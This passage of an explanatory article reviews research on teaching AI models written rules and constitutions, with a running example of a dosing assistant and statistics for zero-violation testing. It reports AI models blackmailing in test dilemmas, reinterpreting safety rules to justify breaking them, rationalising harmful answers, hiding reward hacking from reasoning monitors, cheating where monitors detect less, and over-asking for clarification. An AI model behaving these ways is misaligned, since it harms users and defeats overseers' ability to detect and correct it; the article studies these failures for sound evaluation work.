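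Training close to the test improved the test score without a matching improvement elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on these artificial dilemmas, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on them. Similarly, if a developer finetunes a dosing assistant on requests like those in its test, a perfect score may be little evidence that the assistant handles other requests correctly.

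### Teaching the constitution itself

Kutasov and colleagues next trained a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution, using synthetic document finetuning, the method behind the false claims about cakes and gravity. Combining these documents with stories about AI systems that behave well reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The starting rate is higher than the 22 per cent above mainly because this experiment measures blackmail alone, in a model that had received only a small amount of ordinary chat training.

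None of the documents or stories was aimed at the blackmail test. Many of the stories described how the AI stayed calm or set limits in difficult conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 of these stories (30 million tokens) lowered misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health mattered or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked.

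The documents that worked best resembled ordinary web pages or discussed the constitution in an open-ended way, like a student's report on a country's constitution. The instructions for writing them asked for a range of tones, including critical ones. Models remembered the content less well when the researchers turned documents into chats in which a user asks Claude about its values. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims might teach the model that the assistant makes things up.

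The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) found a much less durable benefit from documents. After training on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals, a Llama model scored 77 per cent on a test of that value, compared with 40 per cent after instruction tuning. The advantage disappeared after finetuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

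### The same methods on Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* adapts both approaches to Gemini 3 Flash, which is much more capable than the Qwen models. The researchers wrote a description of the traits they wanted, generated documents about a Gemini with those traits, and generated chats in which the assistant shows them. They then ran four tests that differed from the training chats. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to endorse delusions. In another, a second model spent five turns trying to make it violate one of its traits.

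Finetuning on the chats improved the results on all four tests, and training on the documents improved most of them, often adding to the effect of the chats. This only partly replicates Li and colleagues' result, because the documents were less dependable than the chats. The team also spent many weeks getting no benefit from documents and often found that the training had severely damaged the model's general abilities. Starting from a pretrained model instead of a finished chat model seemed to help, as did documents that explained how to weigh the traits against each other.

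To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, the researchers generated example chats in which it did so. Each example was sensible by itself, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?" The dataset contained too few questions that needed no clarification, so the model had few examples from which to learn when not to ask.

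Mixing in ordinary chats reduced such side effects. The researchers also had a language model read batches of the training data and look for patterns that were too common. In one dataset, too many replies opened by validating the user's feelings. Removing these replies lowered the pattern's frequency in the trained model's replies from 26 to 20 per cent.

Direct preference optimisation made rejected replies extremely unlikely without making preferred replies more likely, a failure that its formula allows. A modified version avoided this, but the researchers judged it no better overall than ordinary finetuning.

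### Do explained rules hold better than bare ones?

Li and colleagues compared three specs containing the same five rules. The first only stated the rules, the second also gave the reasons for each, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second's length. They used the same amount of training data for each spec. Adding reasons and adding subrules each lowered the rate of agentic misalignment.

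The clearest difference was in policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify breaking it. A model might argue, for example, that deleting it would be irreversible and that its rules require it to prevent irreversible actions. With bare rules, Qwen2.5 did this 20 per cent of the time. Adding subrules lowered the rate to 12 per cent, and adding reasons lowered it to 2 per cent. Qwen3's rates were 6 per cent with bare rules, 2 per cent with subrules and 0 per cent with reasons, which are too low to allow much comparison between the two additions. The Decoder also reports that concrete guidance worked better than general principles such as "behave like an ethical human", so a reason is probably best used alongside a specific rule.

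Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested explained and unexplained rules under more pressure and found little difference between them. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each on one of three constitutions, using documents, chats and reinforcement learning. All three prohibited helping anyone cause serious harm. One gave no reason for its rules, another said the model must follow them because they were in its constitution, and the third derived them from American interests.

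The researchers then rewarded the model for breaking the prohibition whenever a harmful request was written as a maths problem. A model without any constitution training went from answering 8 per cent of these requests harmfully to 82 per cent in 60 steps. Models trained on the constitutions reached 60 per cent in the same time and had almost caught up after 120 steps. Replacing part of the reward with one for following the constitution slowed the rise, but these models still reached 65 per cent. A model whose constitution left out the rule against harm was just as slow to change, so the delay can't have come from that rule.

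The trained models appeared to retain the rule even when they broke it. In 92 per cent of cases, their harmful replies followed written reasoning that the rules didn't cover the request, for example because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". After the same reinforcement learning, such reasoning came before 34 per cent of the original model's harmful replies. The reason given for the rules did not change how often this reasoning appeared.

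This doesn't overturn the result from Li and colleagues. The third constitution's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason is strange and gives a model little help in recognizing harmful requests. A better one might have been harder to argue away. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution. Their experiment does show that rewarding a model for breaking a stated rule can override the rule, whatever its justification. A company that rewards its dosing assistant for satisfying users could teach it to conclude that "most adults take two" is general information, not a dose.

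OpenAI has also moved towards explaining its principles. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the company's spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement in cases their instructions don't cover, while remaining under human oversight, and is exploring training methods that would teach them why the principles matter. It retired much of its detailed style guidance at the same time, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully meet the new version, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters.

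The revision is a statement of intent, and OpenAI has not yet published results showing that the new training works. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the new examples because several considerations favour the same answer, so the examples don't show what the spec requires in hard cases. An example in which every plausible motive leads to the same reply has the same weakness as the trading voyages on which the charter's choice was also the cheapest.

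### When the mention disappears but the act remains

Developers often check a model by reading what it writes before it acts, but training can change this writing without changing what the model does. Google found an example while working on Gemini 4 Argon, the model introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In a small training run, separate from any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

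The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, words related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

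If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned would quadruple, from 11 to 46. A check that counted suspicious words would still show a large improvement.

Training can reduce such a penalty by making the model stop taking shortcuts or by making it stop writing about them, and here it apparently did the latter. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, which supports this explanation. This is also why Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

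Khursheed and colleagues saw a related problem after teaching their models to cheat on programming tasks. On one set of tasks, automatic monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by constitution-trained models than by the original model. The constitution-trained models seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

The same thing could happen to replies. If a developer penalises any reply that puts a number next to "mg", the assistant may learn to write "two of the white ones after breakfast" instead. The penalty would remove the pattern the filter detects but leave the dose. A separate check that the developer never uses in training would be more likely to detect the dose.

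### Telling a recited rule from a followed one

Google DeepMind found that its early document-trained models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation. Berglund and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Pangolin. Recall still has some value as a test, because among the models that Kutasov and colleagues trained on constitution documents, those that remembered the constitution better also tended to behave better on the blackmail test. But a developer who tested only recall would miss most of the failures in these experiments.

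A model doesn't always apply what it has learned about Claude to itself. After training on the constitution, Claude models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a sabotage test when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude.

The following tests, most based on these experiments, would distinguish the two abilities in the dosing assistant. Only the first test mentions the rule in its prompt.

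| Test | Procedure | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Ask which questions about medicines it must decline. | It never learned the rule. A pass shows only that it can recite it. |
| Ordinary requests | Ask for doses in many different wordings. | It knows the rule but doesn't apply it. |
| New cases | Ask about medicines that appear in none of the training chats. | It learned a list of medicines. |
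| New setting | Have it complete a patient's medication chart using software tools. | It learned a rule about chats. |
| Conflicting aims | Describe a user in pain at night, with every pharmacy closed. | It follows the rule only when that costs the user little. |
| Pressure | Have another model argue for a dose over five or more turns. | Persistence overcomes the rule. |
| Different name | Repeat the requests after renaming the assistant. | It has tied the rule to one character. |
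| Harmless requests | Ask how to store tablets, or report an overdose. | It refuses too much, or can no longer do its job. |
| Later training | Repeat all the tests after every further round of training. | The lesson has worn off. |

The test with harmless requests also helps show whether a model is following a rule or has just lost the ability to break it. Google DeepMind's chats contained no tool use, and some models trained on them became worse at using tools. In a test that tempted them to misuse a tool, this weakness could look like a principled refusal. Similarly, an assistant that had lost the ability to discuss medicines would give no doses, whether or not it had learned a rule against giving them.

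The test in a new setting exposed the gap in Claude 4's safety training. Kutasov and colleagues found that even superficial variety in training helps to close such a gap. When their chat-based reinforcement learning included more elaborate system prompts and definitions of tools that the model never needed, the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests.

### What zero violations can prove

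Suppose that a developer sends the dosing assistant 3,000 requests for doses and it declines every one. The true violation rate could still be above zero. If the assistant gives a dose with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n trials is

(1 − p)^n

This is the same calculation as for the active uses of "last". The developer looks for the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. By convention, that is the value at which a clean result would have a 5 per cent chance:

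(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 3,000 trials, it gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This means that if the assistant gave a dose in 0.1 per cent of requests or more, the developer would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in 3,000 trials.

| Trials without a violation | Upper limit on the rate | Doses per million requests at that rate |
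|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |

A single violation in 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent. The developer would need about 3 million trials without a violation to show the rate is below one in a million.

The calculation assumes independent trials, an assumption that is easy to violate. A developer might write 100 requests and sample 30 replies to each. If the assistant either always or never fails on a given request, the 3,000 replies amount to only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3 per cent. Usually, replies to the same request are only partly correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 29 × 0.2, or 6.8, which leaves about 441 effective trials and a limit of roughly 0.7 per cent. Writing more requests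 is therefore much more informative than sampling more replies to the same ones.

Scoring errors also affect the limit. If an automatic grader recognises only 80 per cent of the replies that contain a dose, the limit for 3,000 trials rises from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent. Developers have to measure the grader's accuracy on replies that people have checked, and these should include some that give the dose in words or spread it over several sentences.

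A larger problem is that the limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose that 1 per cent of real requests come late in long conversations, that the test contains none of these, and that the assistant gives a dose in 20 per cent of them. Those requests alone would produce 2,000 doses per million requests overall, twice the limit, however well the assistant did on the rest. More trials of the same kind would not reveal this. Kutasov and colleagues likewise caution that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0 per cent on their current tests of agentic misalignment does not guarantee safety elsewhere.

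Users who want a dose will also search for weaknesses, and random sampling doesn't imitate that search. If a model gives a dose once in a thousand attempts, someone who makes a thousand independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting one at least once. A developer can estimate the ordinary rate from a random sample of real requests, with personal details removed, and then have people or other models try to break the rule on purpose. The developer should keep the two sets of results separate, because failures found through deliberate attempts show where the rule is weak but not how often an ordinary user will receive a dose.
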